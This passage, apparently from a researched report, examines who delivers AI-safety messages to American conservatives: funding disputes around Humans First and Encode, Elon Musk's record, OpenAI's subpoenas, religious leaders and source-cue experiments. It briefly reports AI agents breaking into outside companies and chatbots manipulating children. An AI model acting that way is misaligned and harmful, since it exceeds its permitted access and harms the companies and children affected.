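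In Nebraska, the two groups hired the same law firm within days of each other in January 2026 and spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying by mid-March. On 15 January, a Republican introduced the bill they wanted. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, who introduced a similar bill days later. Hiring the same firm is decent evidence that the groups coordinated. The gift is weaker evidence that money changed Fiefia's mind, because the groups had registered lobbyists in Utah months earlier and legislators rarely write such a bill in a few days. Encode may well have been rewarding a sponsor who already agreed with it. Both groups said they work with legislators of both parties.

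In July 2026 Public First Action tried a more open approach, announcing under its own name a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). But Anthropic had paid for some of the group's education and policy work, so critics could easily call the project Anthropic's, whether or not any of the company's money went into it.

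### What exposure did to Humans First

Humans First is the clearest case of critics tracing a conservative group's money. Two people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that researches AI risks, incorporated Humans First in California in January 2026, and the center gave the group a startup loan. Coefficient Giving had donated more than $10.5 million to the center by early 2024, according to Transformer, which disclosed that Coefficient is its main funder.

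The group began as nonpartisan, with a left wing and a right wing. Alexander McCoy, who had helped to organise events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left. Steinhauser recommended Amy Kremer to lead the right. Kremer had been a Tea Party activist and had helped to organise the Washington rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, so it would be hard to portray her as a secret Democrat.

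Critics attacked the group's funding. A researcher at the conservative Capital Research Center found that the group used a progressive fundraising platform, and Marc Andreessen called this "concerning". The Dossier, published by Innovation Council Action adviser Jordan Schachtel, called the group a front.

In April, about a month after its public launch, Humans First became a purely conservative group with Kremer as chair. She said that the left and right speak to their supporters too differently to share an organisation. Transformer concluded that the criticism had also played a significant part. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside both parties, left as a result, and so did McCoy. Transformer found that the change had, if anything, inflamed the critics. On 23 July the conservative site Townhall published *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against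 Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026).

Kremer's denials still left critics grounds to link Humans First to Dustin Moskovitz. She told Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the group had taken no money from him, that she didn't know who he was, and that he had not given to the center for several years. But she later told Transformer that her group had not yet repaid the center's loan, and she wouldn't give the amount. Even if none of Moskovitz's money reached Humans First, an organisation he had helped to fund had paid to start it. Publishing the size and terms of the loan would have made the link look smaller, or at least stopped people from guessing.

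The exposure didn't drive away the group's best-known allies. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. Kremer was still meeting lawmakers in late July. Transformer found the criticism mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington. At a New Jersey protest against a data centre, none of the demonstrators Transformer interviewed seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives had worried beforehand that the group was too conservative, but they didn't object to its effective altruist money.

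### Sincere, or a front?

Defenders of such messengers argue that sincere conservatives stay credible no matter who funds them. Kremer defends herself this way, saying she is not for sale and would have sold out long ago if she were. Even The Dossier allowed that Bannon's and Beck's doubts about AI might be genuine. It accused the coalition's organisers of having "harvested" existing beliefs, a much less serious charge than buying them.

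Critics answer that a disguised campaign would want conservative credentials above all. The Bull Moose Project claimed that the effective altruist network had hired half a dozen lobbyists and firms with Republican connections "to provide them cover". Schachtel wrote that "you can change the wrapper on a product" but not the ideology of an authentic movement. Donors who need Republican votes do have a reason to recruit Republicans. But if employing Democrats shows a group's bias and employing Republicans shows that it is hiding its bias, no hiring choice could count against the charge.

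Mike Watson of the Capital Research Center offered a fairer test in 2021. He saw nothing inherently wrong with a conservative organisation taking liberal money, but advised scepticism when its positions move left as the money arrives. Allen does well by this test because he had summed up his beliefs about AI as "Humans First" by May 2025, before his talks with the Center for AI Safety about creating the group began that summer. Paxton's concern for children also came before the fight over the ban. Kremer is harder to judge because she joined the cause at about the time the group recruited her. She says stories of chatbots manipulating children moved her, which may be true but can't be confirmed from her record.

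Another test of a messenger's independence is whether they ever depart from the funder's views. Allen rejects the prediction that AI will ruin humanity, and Humans First has campaigned against data centres and for visa restrictions. They would be poor choices for a donor who wanted only to spread warnings of extinction. Republican voters can still take the money into account, and Kremer could answer their remaining doubts more easily if she published details of the loan.

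## Elon Musk as a voice on AI extinction risk

Elon Musk is far better known than Humans First. In a February 2025 poll, only 1% of Americans had never heard of him. He runs Tesla and SpaceX, owns the social network X, and has given Republicans far more than Dustin Moskovitz has given Democrats. He has also warned since 2014 that AI could threaten humanity. In theory, he is the messenger AI safety advocates need on the right.

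### From the first warnings to the slowdown call

In October 2014 Musk told an audience at MIT that building AI was like "summoning the demon", and suggested that regulators should oversee it. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for AI safety research, when the field had very little money. He co-founded OpenAI that December and gave it $44.6 million over five years, according to Fortune (2024). In 2017 he urged state governors to regulate AI before it caused a disaster.

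In March 2023 Musk signed the institute's open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. That same month he incorporated xAI, which now competes with OpenAI and makes the Grok chatbot. The timing makes his signature weak evidence of sincerity, because a company with no model yet would lose nothing from a pause and might use it to catch up.

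Musk's support for SB 1047, the stricter predecessor of California's SB 53, is better evidence. In August 2024 he said that it was a tough call but that the state should probably pass the bill. xAI was already training very large models, so the bill would have bound his own company. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it.

Musk had endorsed Trump that July. He ran the administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), in early 2025, then fell out with the president that June over the budget bill. The bill contained the ban on state AI laws, but Musk complained mainly about the deficit. They later made up. Musk gave Republican candidates $474 million in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Truth Behind Musk’s MAGA Snub* (Thompson, 2026).

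On 12 September 2026, four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace of AI development, not a halt. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) explains that Amodei wanted developers to leave more time between major advances so that they could test each one properly. Altman agreed, and promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. *'Dario is right'* (Brewster, 2026) reports that Musk wrote only those three words, which didn't commit xAI to anything.

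### When he became a Republican figure

The Dispatch's table *Elon Musk Favorability Over Time By Party* (2025) lists the share of each party with a favourable view of Musk and shows how opinion of him divided.

| Date | Republicans | Democrats | Party gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 63% | 31% | 32 |
| October 2022 | 55% | 27% | 28 |
| February 2023 | 61% | 20% | 41 |
| November 2024 | 79% | 15% | 64 |
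| February 2025 | 75% | 13% | 62 |

Republicans already liked Musk much more than Democrats did in April 2022, the month he agreed to buy Twitter, now X. He took over the company at the end of October 2022, and by January 2023 his favourable rating had fallen from 27% to 18% among Democrats and risen from 55% to 64% among Republicans. The gap had widened again by November 2024, after he had campaigned for Trump. Single-party samples are small, so shifts of a few points may be noise, but these shifts are larger.

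Most Democrats therefore disliked Musk before he signed the pause letter, much more likely because of his politics and his running of Twitter than his views on AI. The partisan gap in opinion of him grew by 30 points from the first poll to the last, with 18 points coming from Democrats turning against him and 12 from Republicans warming to him.

Musk appealed less to younger Republicans than to older ones. In a Pew Research Center survey, 47% of Republicans under 30 viewed him unfavourably, compared with 16% of those aged 50 and older (Sakla, 2025, *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg*). Among all adults, the figure was 54%.

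The quarrel with Trump did little immediate damage to Musk's popularity. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025), based on a poll taken while the two were insulting each other online, put Musk's unfavourable rating at 57%, about the same as in April. Republicans still viewed him more positively than other Americans did.

Opinion of Musk had worsened by 2026. The polling average in Silver Bulletin's *How popular is Elon Musk?* put his net favourability, the favourable share minus the unfavourable share, at -18.6 points in early March, down from -7.9 a year before. Individual polls varied widely, with one at -6 and another at -27. Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found 34% favourable and 47% unfavourable in April, a net of -13, but it let people answer "neither", and 16% did.

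Democrats alone probably can't explain the fall in the average. Their net rating of Musk was already -69 in February 2025. If they make up a third of the public and every one of them had turned against him, the national figure would have dropped by only about 10 points, slightly less than it did. Some independents or Republicans very likely came to like him less too. In an openly hostile article, *Elon Musk Says Forget About His “Dark MAGA” Hat and CPAC Chainsaw*, Tangermann (2026) says the decline included Trump voters.

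Two weeks after the Republican defeat in the midterms, Musk told a New York Times conference, "I'm not MAGA". He had once called himself "dark gothic MAGA" (McGreevy, 2026, *Elon Musk says he is 'not MAGA,' in departure from past comments*). The CNN analyst Harry Enten thought Musk was a businessman leaving a failing brand, since Trump's movement had a net rating of -41 in its latest poll. Musk now risks losing the Republicans who liked him as Trump's ally, and one remark is unlikely to win over many Democrats.

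### Did Republicans listen?

Republican officials have mostly not acted on Musk's warnings. When Musk spoke to the governors in 2017, Arizona's Republican governor, Doug Ducey, replied that policymakers don't usually get in the way of entrepreneurs and that he was surprised to hear a call for regulation before anyone knew what they were dealing with.

The best test of Musk's influence came in early 2025, when he had more access to a president than any other private citizen. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". Federal policy was moving away from what Musk had recommended. He may have argued against this privately and lost, or saved his influence for cutting the budget.

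The fight over the ban on state AI laws doesn't show his influence either. Marsha Blackburn talked about children and creators, and other Republicans talked about states' rights. Bannon's side of the party counts Musk among the technology executives it wants to restrain. It would be evidence of his influence if a Republican who had opposed AI rules said publicly that Musk had changed their mind, but no prominent one seems to have done so.

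Musk doesn't seem to have used his money to spread the message either. The $474 million he spent was six times what all the AI super PACs together spent on congressional races in the 2026 cycle. McGreevy describes the spending as a push for Republican congressional candidates, not for AI safeguards. A donor on that scale could have asked candidates to support testing or a slowdown, but if Musk did, it hasn't become public.

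In September 2026 Republican leaders again took the opposite view from Musk. Within days of his post, Trump was calling fears of an AI takeover a hoax. But the White House treated Musk and Amodei differently. Curi and Caputo reported that Trump's surrogates attacked Amodei. Musk attended a White House lunch for technology leaders on 29 September, and on 8 October Trump presented him with the National Medal of Science.

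This suggests that a Republican donor can endorse a slowdown without the administration treating him as an enemy. The comparison is imperfect because Amodei had written a long essay and fought the Pentagon in court, while Musk had posted three words. It also shows only that Musk's party ties protected him, not that they made anyone in the White House take the warning more seriously.

Musk's effect on voters is harder to judge. Coxon, Amodei, Altman and Musk all gave warnings within a week, so a poll taken afterwards can't show which one people were responding to. Researchers have shown focus groups warnings by Musk, Altman and Amodei, but to measure Musk's own effect they would need to show randomly chosen groups the same warning under different names.

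There is equally little sign that Musk's unpopularity drove Democrats away from AI safety. Democrats such as Scott Wiener and Alex Bores were sponsoring the best-known state AI safety bills while their party's opinion of him was falling sharply. Most Democrats probably didn't think of AI safety as Musk's cause.

### Why his word is easy to discount

Musk sells AI, so listeners can suspect him of protecting Grok if he plays down the danger, or of trying to slow his rivals if he plays it up. Grok's record doesn't help his credibility. European regulators have opened investigations into antisemitic content and sexualised material from the chatbot, including deepfake nudes, according to PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*.

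His lawsuit against OpenAI has the same problem. Musk sued in 2024, claiming that the company had abandoned its founding mission by taking billions in outside investment, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026) explains. A charity's former donor could reasonably complain about that, and several AI safety groups agreed with him. But he also wanted three times his donations back and the research behind GPT-4 published. Fortune pointed out that publication would help xAI.

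In April 2026 OpenAI asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI was not a neutral judge of his behavior, but a jury later rejected his suit against the company.

Musk's changes of position make him hard to follow even for someone who trusts him. He wanted early regulation in 2017, a pause in 2023 and a state law in 2024. In July 2026, according to a summary of The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he called AI's momentum inexorable and doubted that humans would still be in control in ten years. He had previously put the risk of catastrophe at 10–20%. He now said people should reduce that risk while enjoying the progress, but seven weeks later he backed a slowdown.

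These views don't strictly contradict each other. Someone can think AI can't be stopped but can be slowed, and the spate of AI agents breaking into outside companies that summer was a good reason to become more worried. But a Republican senator who wanted to follow Musk's advice wouldn't know which bill to vote for.

The July interview contained one specific proposal. Competing labs would examine each other's strongest models for a week or two before release, and their findings would show when government needed to step in. Rivals have the skill and a strong incentive to find faults, but they also have an incentive to exaggerate them. Musk's history with OpenAI shows how quickly an accused company would question the reviewer's motives.

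### OpenAI's subpoenas

In August 2025, while California legislators were still debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy served Nathan Calvin with a subpoena from OpenAI as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Calvin was general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees that was one of the bill's sponsors. He waited until Newsom had signed the law before publishing the details on X that October. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported his accusation that OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit against the company as a pretext to intimidate its critics.

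Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that at least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from an AI company. They included the Future of Life Institute, the San Francisco Foundation and the Midas Project. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, later wrote the study of who was behind the September 2026 backlash, so his experience with the subpoena is relevant to reading it.

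Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the subpoenas on X. He wrote that Musk was suing OpenAI for his own financial benefit, and that Encode had been among the first outside groups to file in Musk's support without fully disclosing its funding. He said OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with someone who had a competing commercial interest. The other groups, he said, had also campaigned against OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company, which Musk was trying to stop. Kwon called subpoenas a routine step in litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

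The question about Musk was reasonable because Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments, and a newsletter republished by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, reported that Encode had received money from the Future of Life Institute, where Musk is an adviser. The funding connects Encode to Musk only weakly, though, because most of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin.

The subpoena to Encode went well beyond this question. thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a commentary very hostile to OpenAI, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests in full. Five concerned ties to Musk, in some cases along with the Future of Life Institute, Meta and Mark Zuckerberg, whom Musk had reportedly tried to involve in a bid for OpenAI. A sixth covered that bid and any others. The other three sought the name of every funder (with amounts and dates), all documents on OpenAI's governance, and all documents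 on SB 53. Kwon answered that lawyers normally begin with "all" and then negotiate a narrower request. That may be true, but even a narrower request about SB 53 could have shown OpenAI how its opponents were lobbying for a law that would regulate it.

The nonprofits denied that Musk was funding them. Calvin said Encode had never spoken to Musk, and Encode refused to hand over its private communications. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk with "man I wish". His group had brought in less than $75,000 the year before. The San Francisco Foundation said it had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk, financial or otherwise. Kwon offered no evidence in his public explanations that Musk had paid any of them.

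The court was reconsidering its decision to allow this line of inquiry after seeing how much OpenAI was asking for. Some of the criticism came from people with less at stake. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that such requests might suit a fight between two large companies but were "really oppressive" for small nonprofits. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though he agreed that Musk was out to get the company.

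The suspicion caused problems even without proof. Encode found lawyers who would work for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston applied for legal insurance, but every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. A few months later, the Washington Examiner criticised Encode for its links to the left instead.

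## Religious leaders as messengers on AI

Clergy don't sell AI products, so critics can't easily accuse them of warning about AI to hurt a competitor, as they accuse Musk and Amodei. Many also have a following among Republicans that few AI researchers could match. Their central argument, that machines should not take over what belongs to human beings, doesn't depend on a forecast. A pastor who says that a machine should never decide to kill someone doesn't lose credibility if 2030 passes without a disaster, as a researcher who predicted one by then would.

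The argument from human dignity is less useful for writing a bill. It is a reason to keep people in charge of weapons, or to stop chatbots from posing as a child's friend, but legislators can't use it to decide which models to test or what to test them for. Clergy have to rely on experts for those questions, and many of the best-known experts work for AI companies.

### What they have asked for

On 21 May 2025 a group of mostly evangelical leaders, 18 by Fox News's count, wrote to President Trump. The two lead signers had good standing with him. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a national Hispanic Christian organisation, spoke at Trump's 2017 inauguration, and that Johnnie Moore sat on an evangelical board for his first campaign.

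In the letter, which appears in full in Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), the signers told Trump that Divine Providence had placed him to guide AI and that America must win the AI race. They suggested an advisory council, or a similar role for an existing agency, that would include people of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive. They said they wanted the AI revolution to accelerate "responsibly" rather than slow down, but they opposed building "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". The letter is stricter than its tone suggests, because a company racing towards superintelligence would have to change course if Trump enforced that limit.

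A month later the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to reject the ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban about a week afterwards, though the Republican governors and Bannon's campaign probably influenced that decision more. The Catholic bishops also wrote to Congress that year. Their letter covered family life, labour, health care, warfare and the environment, and they urged lawmakers to help ensure that AI develops responsibly, according to USCCB's *U.S. Bishops Tell Congressional Leadership that AI Must Serve All of Humanity*.

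The ethics commission of the Southern Baptists, the country's largest Protestant denomination, issued a statement of principles on AI in 2019, which more than 70 faith leaders signed. In 2023 the denomination passed a resolution calling for "the utmost care and discernment" in developing and using AI, which Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts resolution on AI and emerging technologies* describes as probably the first AI ethics statement from a major denomination. In June 2026 the denomination's publisher released the Brentwood Statement (Lifeway, 2026), which urges Christian leaders to resist the pursuit of efficiency and convenience "at any cost". A senator could agree with all three texts without committing to vote for any legislation.

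Churchgoers may also have different worries from AI safety groups. In a survey reported by The Baptist Paper, 28% of Protestant churchgoers said they were not concerned about AI's influence on Christianity and 11% weren't sure, which leaves about 61% who were concerned. The question did not cover catastrophic risks from AI.

The Vatican published the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova* in January 2025, under Pope Francis. According to Catholic Outlook's *Magnifica Humanitas*, the 117-paragraph note argues that intelligence in the full sense includes conscience and responsibility, so no algorithm can replace human judgement. The note also warns against idolatry, since people might put something they made in the place of God. Its call to keep AI in its proper place would make sense even if every AI system were perfectly safe.

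Francis's successor, the American Pope Leo XIV, asked governments for much more. He devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI; encyclicals are among the most authoritative documents a pope can issue. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's encyclical *Rerum Novarum*, and released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Leo called for regulation and for politics "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". PBS reported that he wrote it was "not permissible" to leave irreversible, lethal decisions to AI. He also wanted to free AI from "armed" competition, meaning commercial and geopolitical races as well as military ones.

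The pope and the evangelical ministers disagree about the race with China. The ministers wrote that there was no alternative to winning it, while Leo sees the race itself as part of the problem. A Republican who wants religious support for AI safeguards can cite the ministers without opposing Trump, but only in support of a fairly modest policy.

### How the administration answered the pope

Leo and Trump had already quarrelled in April 2026 over the American and Israeli war in Iran, which the pope opposed. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, said then that the Vatican should stick to "morality" and leave policy to the president (Fortune, 2026). A year earlier, Vance had said that the Catholic Church could offer moral leadership on AI and that Washington could not. A conservative writer who attended the encyclical's launch recalled that remark in the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope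 and the president agree more than you think* (2026) and argued that the Church and the populist right had much in common on AI.

The day after the encyclical's release, Vance called the parts he had read "profound". National Catholic Register's *Vice President Vance* (2026) also quotes him as saying that moral principles never change but their application does. A politician who makes that distinction can praise the pope's principles while rejecting his policies.

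David Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, took a similar approach. He praised Leo's concern for human dignity, then asked how anyone would stop governments from using sweeping power over AI to censor and watch their citizens. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported his reply and added a partisan frame. Its vice president, Dan Schneider, attacked regulation without attacking the pope. He said the Biden administration had shown what government control of technology looks like, and accused it of preparing the way for AI companies with a "leftist bias".

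Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told Fox News he hadn't known that "tech editorializing" was part of the pope's job, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Reignites Feud With the Pope*.

The launch had given critics an easier target, because Leo presented the encyclical alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, three months after Trump had ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. NBC News reported that people had seen Anthropic's involvement as a possible source of conflict with the president. Yet Sacks, who had been attacking the company since 2025, focused his reply on government power. The encyclical would also have been an odd text for Anthropic to sponsor, since Leo warns in it that a "more moral AI is not enough" if only a few people decide what is moral, which is a fair criticism of any company that writes down values for its own model.

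Catholic policy experts thought the encyclical was shaping discussions in Congress and could help produce rules on children's online safety and protections for workers (Flores 2026, *Pope Leo XIV’s Call for AI Guardrails Is Resonating on Capitol Hill*). Their hope was reasonable, and both subjects were popular before Leo wrote about them. Bill Gates and a congressman from Silicon Valley later endorsed the encyclical (McLellan 2026, *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*), but neither is likely to sway many Republicans.

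By September, Leo and Trump disagreed about whether the danger was real. On 28 September, about two weeks after Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, reporters on the papal plane asked Leo about catastrophic risks. He said he wasn't in "panic mode" and slept at night, but that people should take the experts' concerns seriously. He also denied that the warnings were "fake news" spread for financial or other gain, according to ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026).

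Leo was now vouching for other people's sincerity, which is a weaker use of his authority than making a moral judgement about weapons. He has no shares to protect, but he also has no special insight into AI executives' motives. Trump told *Time*, in an interview published three days later, that he wouldn't "kill a thing based on phony threats". A poll released the same day found that only 31% of adults approved of his handling of AI, according to Scanlon (2026), in *Washington Letter*.

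Leo is much more popular than the other people who have warned about AI. Scanlon (2026), in *Poll*, reported that a poll from around the start of June put his net favourability at +37, the highest of the public figures it covered and 54 points above Trump's. Musk's net favourability averaged -18.6 that March. Opinion of Leo also differs less by party. Hertzler-McCain (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 84% of Catholics who lean Democratic and 72% of those who lean Republican approved of him in a Pew survey that month. This 12-point gap compares with 62 points for Musk in early 2025, although the Musk figure is not limited to Catholics.

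However, the share of Catholics with a favourable view of Leo fell from 84% to 78% in a year, according to Catholic Culture's *Most US Catholics view Pope favorably*. The quarrel over Iran is a more likely cause than AI, but Republicans who think less of Leo because of the war may also discount what he says about technology.

### What happened after the climate encyclical

The closest test of a pope's influence on a divided American public is *Laudato si'*, the encyclical published on 18 June 2015 in which Pope Francis called action on climate change a moral duty. At the time, 62% of Catholic Democrats believed that humans were warming the planet, compared with 24% of Catholic Republicans.

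For *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016) surveyed 2,755 people by telephone, about half in the week before the encyclical came out and half in the two weeks after. They added 711 Catholics to their national samples to get better estimates for that group. They compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who hadn't, adjusting for age, education, news habits and other differences.

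On average, people who had heard of Pope Francis's encyclical were no more concerned about climate change than those who hadn't. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives, and the pattern was the same among Catholics. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also rated Francis as less credible on climate change than those who didn't, so they appear to have lowered their opinion of him rather than moved towards his view.

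These differences were small and don't establish causation. People with strong views on climate change follow news about it more closely, so they may have been further apart before they heard of the encyclical. To check, Li and colleagues looked at 602 people who had answered both surveys, including 175 who first learned of the encyclical between the two interviews. The climate views of those 175 did not become significantly more polarised. Opinions of the pope's credibility again differed along political lines. It is therefore doubtful that the encyclical turned conservatives against climate action, but there is somewhat stronger evidence that it reduced Francis's credibility with them. Conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to rate him lower, so a shared faith may have given him some protection.

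Another Annenberg Public Policy Center study, *Pope’s Encyclical Boosted His Credibility on Climate Change, Especially Among Liberals*, similarly found that the encyclical raised Francis's credibility on climate change mainly among liberals and did not directly change people's beliefs.

Two studies found more persuasion. Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020), in *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States?*, used surveys of the same people before and after the encyclical and found that it influenced Catholics through both their factual beliefs and their moral judgements. Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and his colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,212 adults in May 2016 and showed half of them a photograph of Francis. Those people were more inclined to see climate change as a moral issue, especially if they were Republicans, according to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects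 of Pope Francis’ Climate Change Edict*. People who see an issue as moral may still not support a law to address it.

The results may differ because of what else people heard. In Schuldt's experiment, Republicans saw the pope without anyone contradicting him. In June 2015 they heard about him from conservative radio hosts who called his ideas Marxist, and from Jeb Bush, a Catholic running for president, who said he didn't get economic policy from the pope. Li and colleagues note that Catholics' concern appeared to rise four months later, when Francis visited the United States, and suggest that less contentious coverage may have helped. If so, Republican leaders' response mattered about as much as the pope's message.

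Leo was better placed to persuade conservatives in May 2026 than he was by the autumn. Burgum's joke resembled Bush's remark, but the most prominent Catholic Republican in the country had called the encyclical profound. Opinion on AI was also less tied to party than opinion on climate change had been in 2015. Since September, a conservative who hears of Leo's warning is likely to hear at the same time that Trump disagrees. The Associated Press headline about Leo's remarks on the plane began "Contradicting Trump".

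None of these studies tested a messenger like Moore or Rodriguez, whom Republicans already regard as an ally and who avoided contradicting the president. Such a messenger probably loses less credibility with conservatives, though partly because he asks for less.

### Outreach to the pews, and who pays for it

Few American Catholics heard about *Laudato si'* in church. In a July 2015 survey that Li and colleagues cite, 40% of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and 23% of those, or about 9% of all American Catholics, had heard about it at Mass. The rest learned of it from the news, if at all, and so probably heard the political argument along with it. A pastor whom people have known for years might be a more effective messenger, and several AI safety groups are now trying to reach pastors.

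Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI has started Faith Leaders for Secure AI. It offers pastors a handbook with sermon ideas and a benediction, and it scheduled its first online gathering for 23 June 2026. A draft of its web page reserved a space for a quotation from The New York Times, to be added "when the feature lands". This placeholder shows that the initiative is a publicity campaign as well as a ministry, a combination also found in churches.

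The Future of Life Institute gave the May 2025 evangelical letter to journalists and hosts the text on its website, with a form for new signers. It also supports a project by the Institute for Security and Technology and the nonprofit AI and Faith to write teaching materials about AI for pastors and imams. The partners plan to test the materials in churches in Southern California and in mosques around San Francisco and Seattle, according to AI and Faith's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*.

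The institute's largest effort is a grant programme, described in Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges*. It offered up to $1.5 million in total, about a ninth of what Public First's Democratic arm spent on Alex Bores, and chose 16 projects. They include:

- a conference hosted by Latter-day Saints, work towards a "Magna Carta of AI" and a multifaith council in Utah;
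- a Reform Jewish project to inform rabbis about AI and examine its effects on social justice;
- a declaration on Islamic principles for AI by scholars from the Middle East and North Africa;
- podcasts, retreats and training at The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website.

These are plans by particular groups, not official positions of their faiths. Recipients can't use the money for lobbying or to support candidates.

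The programme partly brings back the donor problem that clergy were supposed to avoid. It would be hard to call the money Democratic, since most of the Future of Life Institute's funds came from Vitalik Buterin, who can't legally give to American candidates. It is easier to link the money to effective altruism. The movement's own website advertised the institute's *Request for Proposals, Religious Projects Tackling the Challenges*, and the listing's categories include "Building effective altruism". That may be only a stock label on the site, but an opponent could cite it against any church that took the money.

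The ministers who wrote to Trump have a fairly good case that they are independent of the institute. It had called for a pause in 2023, while the ministers told the president they didn't want AI to slow down. One signer, the pastor Jeff Grenell, told Woolf that he worried about AI replacing critical thought, and that he tells his students to let it write an outline but never a manuscript. His concern sounds more like one from his own teaching than one supplied by a safety group.

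Grant recipients will find this harder. The institute required applicants to name "red lines" that AI must not cross, and referred them to its own position on AI so they could check whether they agreed with it. Each group chose its own lines, but a church that calls for a ban on uncontrollable AI after taking the grant will look less independent than one that had already done so. One of the 16 grants went to New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, for an event in Washington to celebrate Leo's encyclical, titled "Magnificent Humanity" in English.

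## Experiments on source cues and funder disclosure

Studies of the climate encyclical couldn't easily show whether Pope Francis had changed people's minds or whether the people who noticed him already differed from those who didn't. Experiments avoid this problem by describing the same policy to everyone and telling only a randomly chosen group who supports it. If that group answers differently, the name is very probably the reason. Most of this research concerns immigration, health care or climate change rather than AI, but it gives a rough idea of how much support a policy can lose because of who backs it.

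### What a politician's name does

The political scientist Stephen Nicholson ran experiments of this kind during the 2008 presidential election. He asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, choosing policies on which Barack Obama and John McCain agreed. One group read only about the policy, and the others also learned that Obama or McCain supported it. *Polarizing Cues*, Nicholson's 2014 summary in the American Journal of Political Science, reports that McCain's support made Democrats more likely to oppose a policy and Obama's support did the same to Republicans, but neither man persuaded his own party.

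Nicholson's original article, also called *Polarizing Cues* (2012), reports the same pattern for President George W. Bush, who repelled Democrats without winning over Republicans. It also finds that politicians drove people away but party labels did not. This difference matters for AI safety because a story may mention either a party label, as in "Democratic donors," or a named senator.

Contrary to Nicholson, other studies have found that leaders do persuade their own side, which would mean that a famous supporter can help as well as harm. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* sums up dozens, perhaps hundreds, of experiments in which people on average moved towards the positions of parties they liked and away from those of parties they disliked. Coppock (2025) found both effects when he reanalysed the experiments in a book on partisanship.

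The repelling effect is also somewhat uncertain. Anthony Fowler and William Howell found that partisans updated their views in response to leaders of both parties. Hertz (2021) thought this result fitted poorly with earlier research and set out to replicate it. Boudreau (2016) reviews studies in which endorsements helped people choose in line with their own preferences, misled them, or had no effect. Advocates therefore shouldn't assume that every Democratic endorser loses them Republican votes, though that assumption is safer when Republicans already dislike the politician.

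Donald Trump's changes of position allowed a better test of how far people will follow a leader. During his 2016 campaign he took both liberal and conservative positions on issues such as abortion, guns and the minimum wage, so researchers could truthfully attribute either to him. Barber and Pope (2018) did this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, using a survey of 1,300 Americans. They told one group about Trump's liberal statements and another about his conservative ones, and didn't mention him to a third. For example, people in the first group read that he supported a minimum wage above $10 an hour and then gave their own view, according to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*.

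Many people followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Strong Republicans, people who approved of him, people who knew little about politics and self-described conservatives were the most likely to do so. The self-described conservatives are the most surprising group, since they moved towards liberal policies when they heard that Trump backed them.

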